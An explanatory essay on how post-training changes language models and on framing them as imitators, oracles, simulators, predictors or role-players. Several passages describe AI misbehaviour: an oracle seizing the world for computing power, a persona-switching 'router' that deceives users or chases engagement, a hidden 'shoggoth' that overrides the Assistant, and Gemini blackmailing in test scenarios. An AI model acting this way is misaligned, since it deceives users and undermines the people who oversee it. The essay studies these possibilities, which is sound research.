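Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Comparing models on a single attempt can be misleading. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 per cent chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5 per cent on average and the trained model 54 per cent. With 100 attempts, the base model solves about 99 per cent on average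 and the trained model 60 per cent.

Real models behaved much like this in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but their base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

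With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) nonetheless argues that the measure is at fault. When an attempt counted as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, reinforcement learning helped at every value of k. Reading a few dozen solutions can't settle that disagreement. The base models also caught up on programming problems, and those results are harder to attribute to luck because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

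Yue and colleagues also examined a model trained to predict worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model beat its base model at every k. In this comparison, imitation extended the range of problems a model could solve and reinforcement learning did not, which makes sense if the model being imitated is more capable than the one learning from it.

### Changing only how tokens are drawn

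If reinforcement learning mainly makes likely solutions likelier, sampling tokens differently might do the same without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised the probability of each complete text to a power α and sampled texts in proportion to the result.

Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole solutions, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens those of one token at a time. Suppose a model can produce one solution that begins with "Let", with a probability of 0.4, and three that begin with "So", with a probability of 0.2 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first token, giving weights of 0.4² = 0.16 for "Let" and 0.6² = 0.36 for "So", so the model begins with "So" 69 per cent of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions instead gives weights of 0.16 for "Let" and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for "So", so the model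 begins with "Let" 57 per cent of the time. Power sampling thus favours an opening that leads to one likely solution over an opening that leads to several less likely ones.

No program can list every possible text, so Karan and Du's program approximates the result. It writes a passage, picks a random point, rewrites everything after that point, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing how probable the model finds the two. With α = 4, it produced these results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

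| Method | Problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 78.5% |

Low temperature alone gave two thirds of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Power sampling gave 87 per cent of it but generated nearly nine times as many tokens. Power sampling also beat the trained models on programming problems, but those models had been trained only on mathematics, and one had become worse at programming than its base model. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) made the method more than ten times faster and interpreted the gains as evidence that the reasoning ability was largely latent in the base model.

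Results were different on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's success rate from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent on 120 problems from the AIME, a demanding American school competition. Power sampling gave no consistent gain over always choosing the most likely token. The sampler may explain part of this failure, since it nearly doubled the share of responses that ended without an answer. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) argues that existing samplers approximate the sharpened distribution poorly, so their failures don't show that accurate sharpening would fail.

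The researchers then ran the base and trained models side by side. The base model wrote the solution, except where the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. In those cases, about 4 per cent of tokens, the program used the trained model's choice. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. All the resulting solutions began with "Alright", and making the base model start with that word and continue alone recovered 35 per cent of the gain. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices.

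The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution if something else made a few decisions for it, which is strong evidence that reinforcement learning reuses what the model learned in pre-training. But those few decisions improved results almost as much as the whole training run did, and none of the sharpening methods tested on these problems produced them. Taking the decisions from the trained model also avoided some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found. Within 256 attempts, the combined models solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone.

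### Ciphers, chess puzzles and combined skills

Marks and colleagues cite two experiments from 2025 that give conflicting evidence on whether post-training can teach a model new abilities. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggled to learn new ciphers of kinds that were uncommon in their pre-training data, which suggests that post-training depends on what a model has already learned. Donoway and colleagues found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appeared to learn to solve them from scratch.

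A follow-up paper, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026), measures in bits the difference between drawing out an ability and teaching one. It records the model's loss on each training example before the model learns from it, subtracts the final model's average loss on new examples, and adds up the results. If the first five losses are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 bits and the final loss is 1 bit, the model has absorbed 7 + 3 + 1 = 11 bits of usable information. Drawing out an ability should take far fewer bits than teaching one, because an example only has to indicate which existing skill to use. The researchers trained small subsets of a model's parameters and found that they reached capacity at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for abilities the model already had, and at more than 1 bit for new ones. Teaching the underlying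 skill first cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

Many gains from fine-tuning seem to require only small changes to the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Both papers support the view that some abilities are latent and others are not. But the measure in bits applies only to supervised fine-tuning, and nobody has yet extended it to reinforcement learning.

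*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning in chess. The researchers trained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move. They then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a network only if every move was right. On easy puzzles, this made correct moves that were already likely even more likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started with almost none, but it also made wrong moves more likely. The networks' success rate in a single attempt rose, but for the larger networks the success rate within 16 attempts barely changed. Networks that were better at predicting human games before reinforcement learning performed better after it.

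According to *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), general language models play chess too weakly for reinforcement learning alone to improve them much, partly because the web has few chess analyses that spell out the reasoning.

The strongest evidence that post-training can create new skills comes from combining existing ones. In a 2025 study, Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. Two later experiments suggest that this result doesn't hold in general. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the model could do each part of chains of three to five algebra problems, but reinforcement learning on the chains helped only if it had already seen worked examples of two-part chains.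 *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used chains of four operations on strings of text. Direct reinforcement learning never reached 3 per cent accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combinations raised accuracy to about 40 or 48 per cent, depending on the operations. Further training then raised it to 50 and 61 per cent, with half as much training in total.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) explains the conflict by arguing that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do.

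| Can the base model do the individual steps? | Does it ever produce a whole solution? | Likely effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Makes existing solutions more frequent |
| Yes | Hardly ever | Can teach it to combine the steps, if some attempts succeed |
| No | Hardly ever | Little, until other training supplies the missing steps |

This fits most of the results. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), for example, trained models combined programming skills in tasks they had almost never solved before, but they still solved almost none of the tasks that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution.

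It also shows why the dispute is partly about how many attempts a base model should get before we say it lacks an ability. Suppose that a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It then produces a complete solution about six times in a million attempts. If training on easier problems first raises the success rate of each step to 80 per cent, the model produces a complete solution in about one attempt in nine, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to reward. A researcher who gave the base model 256 attempts would say that training had created the ability, while one who gave it ten million would say that training had drawn it out.

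### One character among many

Post-training also gives a model a steady manner and a set of values. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model to explain this. In their account, pre-training teaches the network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines the network's model of one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how a chatbot behaves.

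On this account, each training example is evidence about a character. When developers reward a reply, the network shifts towards characters who would have given it. The network can also learn about the Assistant from descriptions alone. In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

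Some of the best evidence comes from comparing networks before and after post-training. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into features, each active on only some inputs. An autoencoder fitted to a base model usually works well on the chat model made from it, so most features seem to keep their meaning. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active when the network processes text about people behaving this way, and strengthening them makes the Assistant do the same. Features for other chatbots and for computer-controlled video game characters are also often active in the Assistant's conversations. The Assistant axis that Lu and colleagues found in base models is consistent with these findings.

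Post-training could have built the Assistant from new features, so this reuse of features from pre-training is evidence for the account. The reuse may be less complete than it looks, however. Marks and colleagues warn that features learned in pre-training may be easier for people to interpret than features learned later. If so, researchers would mostly find the older features.

Post-trained models keep some human habits that developers had no obvious reason to teach. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology", as if it were human. Training for accuracy would discourage this wording, but a network that draws on human characters to produce the Assistant might well use it.

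### Where trained models stop predicting

On a stricter version of the account, post-training only conditions the network, as a prompt does, and a chat model is still a pure predictor. Some behaviour supports this. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats, without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as a line in a data file and completed the file.

A coin-toss test gives the opposite result. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give Claude. If it lands heads, Claude is to work out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, one of the tasks it most often chooses, and if it lands tails, Claude is to write a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the user states the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per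 cent. Across 50 versions, which used five tasks of each kind and swapped which side of the coin led to which task, the trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. Its base model typically gave each outcome about 50 per cent.

The trained model's answer is a very poor prediction of a fair coin. Giving each side 50 per cent results in a loss of 1 bit per toss. Giving one side 88 per cent and the other 1 per cent results in a loss of 0.18 bits half the time and 6.64 bits the other half, an average of 3.4. The words being predicted were the user's, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own replies. This rules out the idea that the trained network simply predicts what such a user would write. It doesn't show where the preference comes from, and Marks and colleagues describe several views of whether anything besides the Assistant has goals.

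Post-training also adds some features. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which fewer than 1 per cent of features were specific to the chat model. These features often concerned refusals, responses to false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate speakers. A small share of features can still have a large effect, just as 4 per cent of the tokens accounted for most of the gain on AIME problems.

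### The proofs of 2026

A commenter on Nardo's 2022 post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* imagined giving a future predictor a heading that announced an extensively verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The commenter thought the model might conceivably continue with a valid proof. Another commenter expected a model trained only to predict text, without reinforcement learning or other additions, to have at least some limits.

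A base model would probably have continued the heading with a flawed proof. Many proofs of the hypothesis had been announced before 2026, and all had failed, so a good predictor would predict that the next one would fail too. Even a model that predicted a correct proof would have had to write the finished argument from the first line, unless it treated the document as a place to try and discard ideas.

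Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the actual proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Claude had gone through post-training, in which Anthropic reinforces some responses over others. Alpöge guided the approach at first but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

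None of the people whose writing Claude had learned from could prove the hypothesis, so a system built on a language model can go beyond its human sources. Alpöge contributed to the proof, but his account credits Claude with much of the final stage, and other results that autumn needed less human help. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. In a passage that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

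The proof of the Riemann hypothesis combined a pre-trained network, further training, a mathematician's guidance and a proof checker. Its success doesn't reveal what each contributed, or how much training on prediction alone could have achieved. To isolate the effect of the further training, the right comparison would be a base model with the same guidance and proof checker.

The checker alone could greatly improve a model's chance of producing a correct proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who ran his own computer checks on the result, also confirmed a shorter version of the proof, which has 76,000 lines. If a model wrote each line of such a proof correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, it would produce a faultless proof about once in 10³³ attempts without feedback. If a checker identified each faulty line and the model could rewrite it, the same model would need to repair only about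 76 lines. However, checking can't fix an approach that is wrong from the start, and Alpöge says he guided the approach.

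## Is the model an imitator, an oracle, a simulator or an agent?

A system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis is hard to describe as a copier of human text, but people disagree about what to call it instead. Their choice affects what they expect from it. Someone who thinks of a model as an oracle worries about wrong answers, while someone who thinks of it as an agent worries about what goals it might have. *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* treats such framings as idealised types and points out that people can easily misunderstand each other when their framings differ and are left unstated.

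People who favor different framings may also mean different things by "the model": the network, the program that repeatedly draws a token from the network and feeds it back, or the character whose words the program produces. A framing can fit one of these and mislead about the others. It can also fit a base model but not the same network after post-training.

### Imitators and parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the imitator view its best-known name, the "stochastic parrot", in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance. In Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender explained that a language model reproduces patterns from its training data and fits them together haphazardly. The metaphor was a warning against being fooled when the output reads like something a person meant. In *Large Models of What?* (2024),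 Birhane and McGann object to a deeper assumption, that a natural language is complete and that a model could capture its essential characteristics. In their view, fluent output is an engineering achievement that people mistake for human linguistic agency.

People who hold this view expect a model to do badly on tasks unlike anything in its data. They worry most about users who trust fluent text, huge collections of text that nobody has documented, and the money and energy used in training. They can easily overlook the possibility that a model will do something none of its sources could.

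The Othello experiments are the clearest evidence against the idea that networks work like parrots. A network that picks legal moves on boards no game could reach is not piecing together games it has seen. Bender's warning still applies, because a network can represent a board accurately and still confidently write something false about another subject.

### Oracles, genies and tools

Before language models were capable enough to study, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others tried to work out what kinds of powerful AI might exist. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, by Scott Alexander, explains their categories using global warming as an example. An agent whose goal was to stop global warming would keep working on it without further instructions. A genie would carry out a single order, such as writing an angry letter to the coal industry, and wait for the next. An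 oracle would answer a question, such as how best to stop global warming, and wait for the next. Researchers also discussed tools, such as mapping programs, which do one job when somebody uses them.

A base model could answer the same question well or badly depending on how it was phrased. A chat assistant looks like an oracle because it waits for a question and answers in text, but a wrong answer from an oracle would mean that it lacked the knowledge, and rephrasing the question should make little difference. Alexander retells the story of a user who got a poor answer to a question, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. The model could have given the good answer the first time, but pre-training rewards the most likely continuation, and people often follow a question with a poor answer. A question-and-answer test can therefore underestimate what a network can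 do, and nobody can try every prompt to find its limit.

Post-training brings models closer to oracles. One commenter on a 2023 LessWrong post called ChatGPT a prototypical oracle, though not a superintelligent one, because its probabilities no longer represented what text was likely to come next. Reinforcement learning rewards the truth on problems with checkable answers, but when people judge the replies, it rewards what they believe or like. Today's models also run commands and operate browsers, so whether a model waits passively for questions now depends on how people deploy it.

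According to Alexander, Bostrom worried that an oracle might be an agent whose goal is to answer questions. It might take over the world to get more computing power, or turn the universe into uniform goo so that "a uniform goo" would be the right answer to every question. Alexander could never tell whether such scenarios were too silly to take seriously. A more common problem with the oracle framing is that people treat a reply as the network's best judgement, when it may depend on the character that the prompt suggests.

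### The rule and what it plays out

In September 2022, a pseudonymous writer known as Janus argued that GPT-3 was a simulator rather than an imitator, an oracle or an agent, and compared it to the laws of physics. In this comparison, the text so far is the state of a world, and each token drawn from the network's probabilities moves that world to a new state. The same rule applies at every step, whether the text describes a thunderstorm or a general planning a battle.

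Janus's central distinction is between this rule and the things it simulates, which Janus called simulacra. Suppose two students sit the same exam, and one passes and the other fails. The same laws of physics govern both students, but the results only reflect what each student knows. Similarly, GPT-3 may write a competent student's answers after one prompt and a hopeless student's after another. Asking whether "the model" knows the material doesn't specify which character is answering.

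Janus argued against classing GPT-3 as an agent because an agent normally has one set of goals, whereas a single page of GPT-3's output can contain a detective and a murderer who want opposite things. Both characters disappear when the scene ends, and the network continues with whatever comes next. One could still describe the network as an agent whose only goal is accurate prediction. Such an agent would have reasons to write text that is easy to predict, to improve itself and to avoid being switched off. Janus saw no reason to expect this from GPT-3, because pre-training compares each prediction with a token that is already fixed, so the network never gets a better score because of the effects of text it generated.

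Generative adversarial networks show why this matters, because a network trained this way determines which examples a second network judges. Janus describes one trained on anime pictures that always drew characters with their hands hidden. Hands are difficult to draw, and leaving them out could keep the second network from detecting the pictures as fake. A network trained to predict existing pictures can't avoid hands, since it incurs a loss on every hand in the data.

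The objections to the other categories, genie and tool, rest on how varied the training text is. A genie obeys instructions, but in that text obedience is only one of many things that can follow an instruction. When Alexander told a base model to write a poem about trees, it bungled the request. A tool is built for a particular job, and pre-training gives the model no particular job beyond prediction.

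Behaviour cloning is a closer description. Janus accepted that GPT-3 is an example of it but thought the term suggested too little, because it brings to mind a single demonstrator, like the driver of Pomerleau's van. Saying that the prompt selects a demonstrator from a large collection doesn't solve the problem, because most prompts describe situations that nobody recorded, and the prompt changes with every token the network adds. A model can also outperform its best demonstrator. Janus gave the Decision Transformer as an example, since it could produce high-scoring behaviour although its training data consisted of random actions. Janus thought that a language model clones the way situations develop, which applies to far more situations than the training text contains.

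### Any goal, at any skill up to the model's own

Janus further concluded that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, pursuing them with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. This claim, called the prediction orthogonality thesis, builds on an older thesis in AI safety that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If agents can also be predicted, a good enough predictor can predict agents with any combination of intelligence and goals.

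For example, a network that predicts chess games well enough to find strong moves can also predict a beginner's blunders, or the moves of a parent who is trying to lose to a small child. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned by being rewarded for winning. Given the first 20 moves of a game by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, it would continue with the moves it rated best, regardless of who had been playing.

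A predictor's output need not serve the interests of the characters in it. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) gives the example of a hero in a story. Such stories usually have adversaries, so including them improves the prediction even though it is bad for the hero. This is an odd relationship between a network and an agent it produces. In AlphaZero, the network and the player have the same aim, because training improved the network at what the player is trying to do.

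This framing draws attention to which characters a model plays. A model could play a kind doctor in one conversation and a capable fraudster in the next, and a more powerful model could play a more capable fraudster. Bereska and Gavves write that dangerous agents could arise as characters within the text or through reinforcement learning on the network itself.

The thesis is about what a predictor *can* simulate. How often each kind of character appears depends on the training text and the prompt. The thesis also assumes, as Janus stated, that the network does what the prediction loss rewards. People who forget this may call a model "just a simulator" and conclude that the network has no aims of its own, which the thesis assumes but does not show. Alexander wrote in 2023 that he didn't expect pure text prediction to become agent-like however good it got. That may be right, but calling a model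 a simulator is not evidence for it.

### Why some critics prefer "predictor"

Bereska and Gavves hypothesise a strong form of the simulator view, in which a text predictor will simulate the causal processes that created the text if training optimises it strongly enough. Yudkowsky rejects this idea in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argues that a mind good at predicting how a flint handaxe will chip uses knowledge about flint, and does not contain a part that behaves like a handaxe and a simpler part that works out which handaxe to be. He expects the same of predicting people. Working out exactly who is speaking and what they will say seems to him harder mental work than speaking.

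The handaxe is a counterexample to the claim that prediction requires copying, although copying is sometimes the easiest method. A network can hardly do better than carry out the division when it predicts the next line of a correct long division, but copying the author would not help it predict the text that produced a given hash. A network may well copy in some cases and not in others, and only examining its activations could show which it did in a given case.

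Janus's defenders reply that the simulator claim was never about the inside of the network. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests that people use "GPT" for both the network and the system that repeatedly draws tokens from it, and that only the system is rightly called a simulator. This makes the claim easier to defend but weaker, because if the whole text so far is the state, any program that writes one token at a time has a rule for getting from one state to the next. The framing is informative only if something simpler than the whole text, such as a character's mood or the weather in a story, changes in a regular way.

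Beth Barnes, in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, describes mistakes that she thinks the word "simulator" encourages. Some people she had met imagined that a perfect language model could display the contents of a particular computer if the prompt looked like that computer's terminal. But a language model is trained to predict what would come next if the text had somehow been in the training data, and that might well be a made-up terminal session rather than what is really on the machine. Similarly, a prompt describing an experiment too expensive for anyone to have run would probably get the sort of result that a person would invent.

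In another of her cases, a prompt introduces a blog post but gives only its title, then asks what the post says about the history of the field. The model answers as though it had read the post. Barnes thinks this happens partly because web pages often lose text or images when developers process them, so the training data contain discussions of things that are missing. The simulator framing had led someone to tell her that no training could teach a model to distinguish missing text from text it was given, apparently because it would be simulating a person reading a web page either way. Barnes disagreed. She argued that copying a quotation and inventing one require different processing in the network, so there should be a way to tell which is happening.

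*You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* (2023) makes a related point with a model's reviews of nonexistent films, written in the voices of characters known for their honesty. An honest character should have admitted to never having heard of the film, but the model wrote the reviews anyway, as one would expect if it was predicting what follows a request for a review. A defender of the simulator framing could reasonably answer that the prompt set up a world in which the film exists. But then the framing is compatible with both outcomes, so it did not predict either.

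### One text, many possible worlds

In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, Ryan Greenblatt (2023) makes the more technical criticism that a prediction does not correspond to any single simulation. He gave an OpenAI model the beginning of a news story in which Senator John McCain had been seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. The model assigned a probability of about 90 per cent to the text coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. It presumably could not identify the writer or the publication date, so its next-token probabilities combined many possible sources, as in the sum over authors.

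The small networks that tracked belief states support Greenblatt here. They represented probabilities for all the hidden states at once, and one is selected only when a token is drawn. If three suspects in a detective story are equally likely to be the murderer, a hundred continuations sampled from the same page will accuse each of them about 33 times. Before sampling, the network does not represent any one suspect as the murderer, whereas a novelist usually has one in mind.

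Greenblatt's other objection is that a system can be very good at prediction and very bad at generating text. He imagines adding a new token to a model's vocabulary, one that never occurs in the training data, and giving it a probability of 1 per cent at every position. All the other probabilities shrink by 1 per cent, so the loss rises by −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.015 bits per token. This is a small increase, yet the chance that a 1,000-token rollout contains the new token is

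1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996.

No training document contains the token, so the loss doesn't constrain what the model writes after it. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that long rollouts will resemble the training text, and Greenblatt notes that models often fall into repetitive loops that people rarely write. The objection applies only to imperfect predictors, which include every real model.

Greenblatt and Barnes prefer to ask what the model would predict next, given its training data. This approach emphasises the risk that a network knows more than any character it plays and reasons in ways those characters would not. Its own weakness is that people stop distinguishing the network from its characters. One person who replied to Greenblatt complained that the word "predictor" leads to confused questions, such as whether GPT is an agent that just wants to minimise its loss. A researcher whose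 work Greenblatt drew on had chosen "predictor" for much the same reasons as he did, but thought the two camps were describing the same thing.

### A training task is not a description of the result

"Predictor" is ambiguous in another way. It can mean a network that developers trained to predict, or one whose internal workings are aimed at prediction. A network that fits the first meaning does not necessarily fit the second.

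Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction, but a person solving a mathematics problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same brain to choose celibacy. Likewise, a network that learned arithmetic because it lowered the loss may simply do the arithmetic. The comparison shows that we can't reliably infer a network's mechanism from its training task. Finding out what the mechanism is requires experiments.

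*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) tests whether a post-trained network predicts what its usual character would say or has in effect become that character. The researchers wrote about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain false belief and that the belief is false. They trained Qwen3-32B on these documents and then asked it questions. If the network predicts what Qwen3 would say, it should repeat the mistake when told that it is Qwen3 and avoid it when told that it is Claude. If it has become a helpful character, it should use what it knows and avoid the mistake in both cases.

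The results fell between the two. When the mistake was a harmless one about biochemistry, the network made it more often as Qwen3 than as Claude. This happened much less when the mistake could hurt somebody, such as believing that a toxic nickel compound forms only at industrial temperatures. When the researchers put some of the documents in the prompt instead of training the network on them, it attributed the belief to Qwen3 but did not make the mistake itself.

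In a further test, the researchers taught the network facts about 2025 and the claim that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. The network cited that cutoff and declined to answer in 5 to 6 per cent of cases as Qwen3, 2 per cent as Claude, and 17 per cent when told to role-play Qwen3 as well as it could. The researchers concluded that the network was mostly just being Qwen3, with some signs of predicting Qwen3's behaviour. They tested only one model, and it may have taken "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave as the documents described.

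The coin-toss test is stronger evidence that some trained models are not pure predictors, because post-training had shifted Claude's predictions towards the outcome that suited the Assistant.

### Someone playing a part

In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing what chatbots do as role play. People could then say that the character believes or wants something without attributing beliefs or wants to the network. This framing is convenient because ordinary psychology predicts a well-drawn character's behaviour fairly accurately. Marks and colleagues cite that work as one source of their own view.

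It also discourages people from taking a chatbot's account of itself at face value. Alexander points out that ChatGPT would say it was Darth Vader if developers had rewarded that answer, and that it says it is a language model because they rewarded that one. The statement is true, but the training would have worked equally well if it were false. Lu and colleagues describe the Assistant, the character the chatbot plays, as an amalgam of many character types, which could bring unwanted associations.

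The role-play metaphor suggests a player who exists apart from the role, as actors have lives and opinions of their own. Janus objected to the idea of a persistent role-player because it adds a hidden agent for which base models give no evidence. The metaphor may also make bad behaviour seem less serious than it is, since a model playing a thief can still move the money if it has access to a bank account.

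Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that something in the system plays the Assistant as an actor plays a role. A faithful actor would perform the Assistant as well as possible, so anyone who understood the Assistant could predict what the system would do. An unfaithful actor would use the role to pursue other aims, like an actor who makes Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. The Qwen researchers thought that the network's resistance to repeating harmful mistakes suggested something with values, perhaps like an actor. Even without an actor, a network might continue a conversation as a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt. The Assistant would have no plan to become corrupt, so examining its intentions early in the story would not reveal the coming change.

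### Operating system, router and shoggoth

Marks and colleagues arrange the possibilities for a post-trained model by how much agency lies outside its characters. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, preferring some outcomes, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcomes.

At one end is the view that the network is like a computer's operating system, which runs whatever programs people install and does not share their purposes. On this view, the network runs characters such as the Assistant, and every goal in its output belongs to a character. Post-training may change how the network portrays the Assistant, or add something like a filter that blocks sexual content, but it creates no new agent. If this view is right, making the system safe means giving the Assistant good intentions and the network enough skill to portray them.

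The shoggoth view is at the other end. It is named after a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, which a popular drawing shows wearing a small smiling mask that stands for the polite chatbot. On this view, the network has goals of its own that may be nothing like a human's, and it plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. It could stop playing the Assistant in unusual circumstances. Knowing the Assistant well would then be of limited use, because the network could override it at any time.

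The router view falls in between. Marks and colleagues picture it as a small shoggoth turning a carousel of masks. In this view, the network always speaks as some recognisable character, but post-training has taught it a simple rule for choosing which one. If developers trained a system to keep users engaged, the rule might be to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted to.

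Their example of deception by a router is more troubling. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or to play Alice until someone mentions those Olympics and then switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. Both mislead the user, but in the second case a search for a dishonest character would find none. Marks and colleagues expect such a router to be cruder than the characters, and its aims to be easy to guess from its training.

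The evidence doesn't show which view is right. Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly continue documents much as base models do, which counts against a shoggoth with steady aims of its own. There are exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given an unfinished list of instructions for making anthrax, even though the text included no user or Assistant. This result and the coin toss count against the strictest operating-system view, which holds that the network only predicts.

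Each camp can explain the exceptions. On the shoggoth view, the network has taken on preferences that match the Assistant's, while on the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into everything the network writes. *What would it mean if assistants are privileged* describes a similar idea, persona dominance, in which the Assistant gradually spreads through the whole model. If an experiment found the network pursuing something the Assistant clearly did *not* want, leakage would be a much less plausible explanation.

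Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect little agency outside the characters a model portrays. Post-training may teach a network little that is new, and a network that can already portray thousands of goal-directed people can produce a goal-directed assistant by adapting one of them. They compare this to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. This reasoning has a limit, because AlphaZero had no characters to adapt and reinforcement learning still produced a player that pursues victory. The argument from reuse becomes weaker as developers do more reinforcement learning, and in settings further from anything people have written about. Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they had not noticed it weakening during 2025, when such training grew a great deal.

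People sometimes treat the masked shoggoth as a consequence of the simulator framing. *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* argues that users only talk to the mask, so they cannot know whether the shoggoth is "in agony or ecstasy". A commenter called this a misreading because Janus had denied that anybody was behind the mask. Both views distinguish the network from the character, but they disagree about whether the network wants anything.

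### Predictions that make themselves true

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* tries to explain how a predictor could become an agent without acquiring a separate goal. In pre-training, the next token is fixed whatever the network predicts. Once a model writes messages and runs commands, its predictions help determine what happens, and it can learn that they do. The post therefore defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the system holds it. If believing "I will pick up that glass of water" reliably leads to picking it up, the belief is an action. A goal is an outcome that the system expects to happen and believes depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because nothing the system does affects it, and "I will freeze" isn't one because the system considers it unlikely.

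The post applies this to tests in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, recognised that a scenario was artificial. It still behaved unethically about a quarter of the time, and once remarked that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". The post takes this to mean that Gemini was producing whatever made the most coherent story, whereas an agent with settled preferences would have chosen more consistently. But a role-player who thought the scenario was fiction could also behave this way, so these tests don't favour the new view over the older one.

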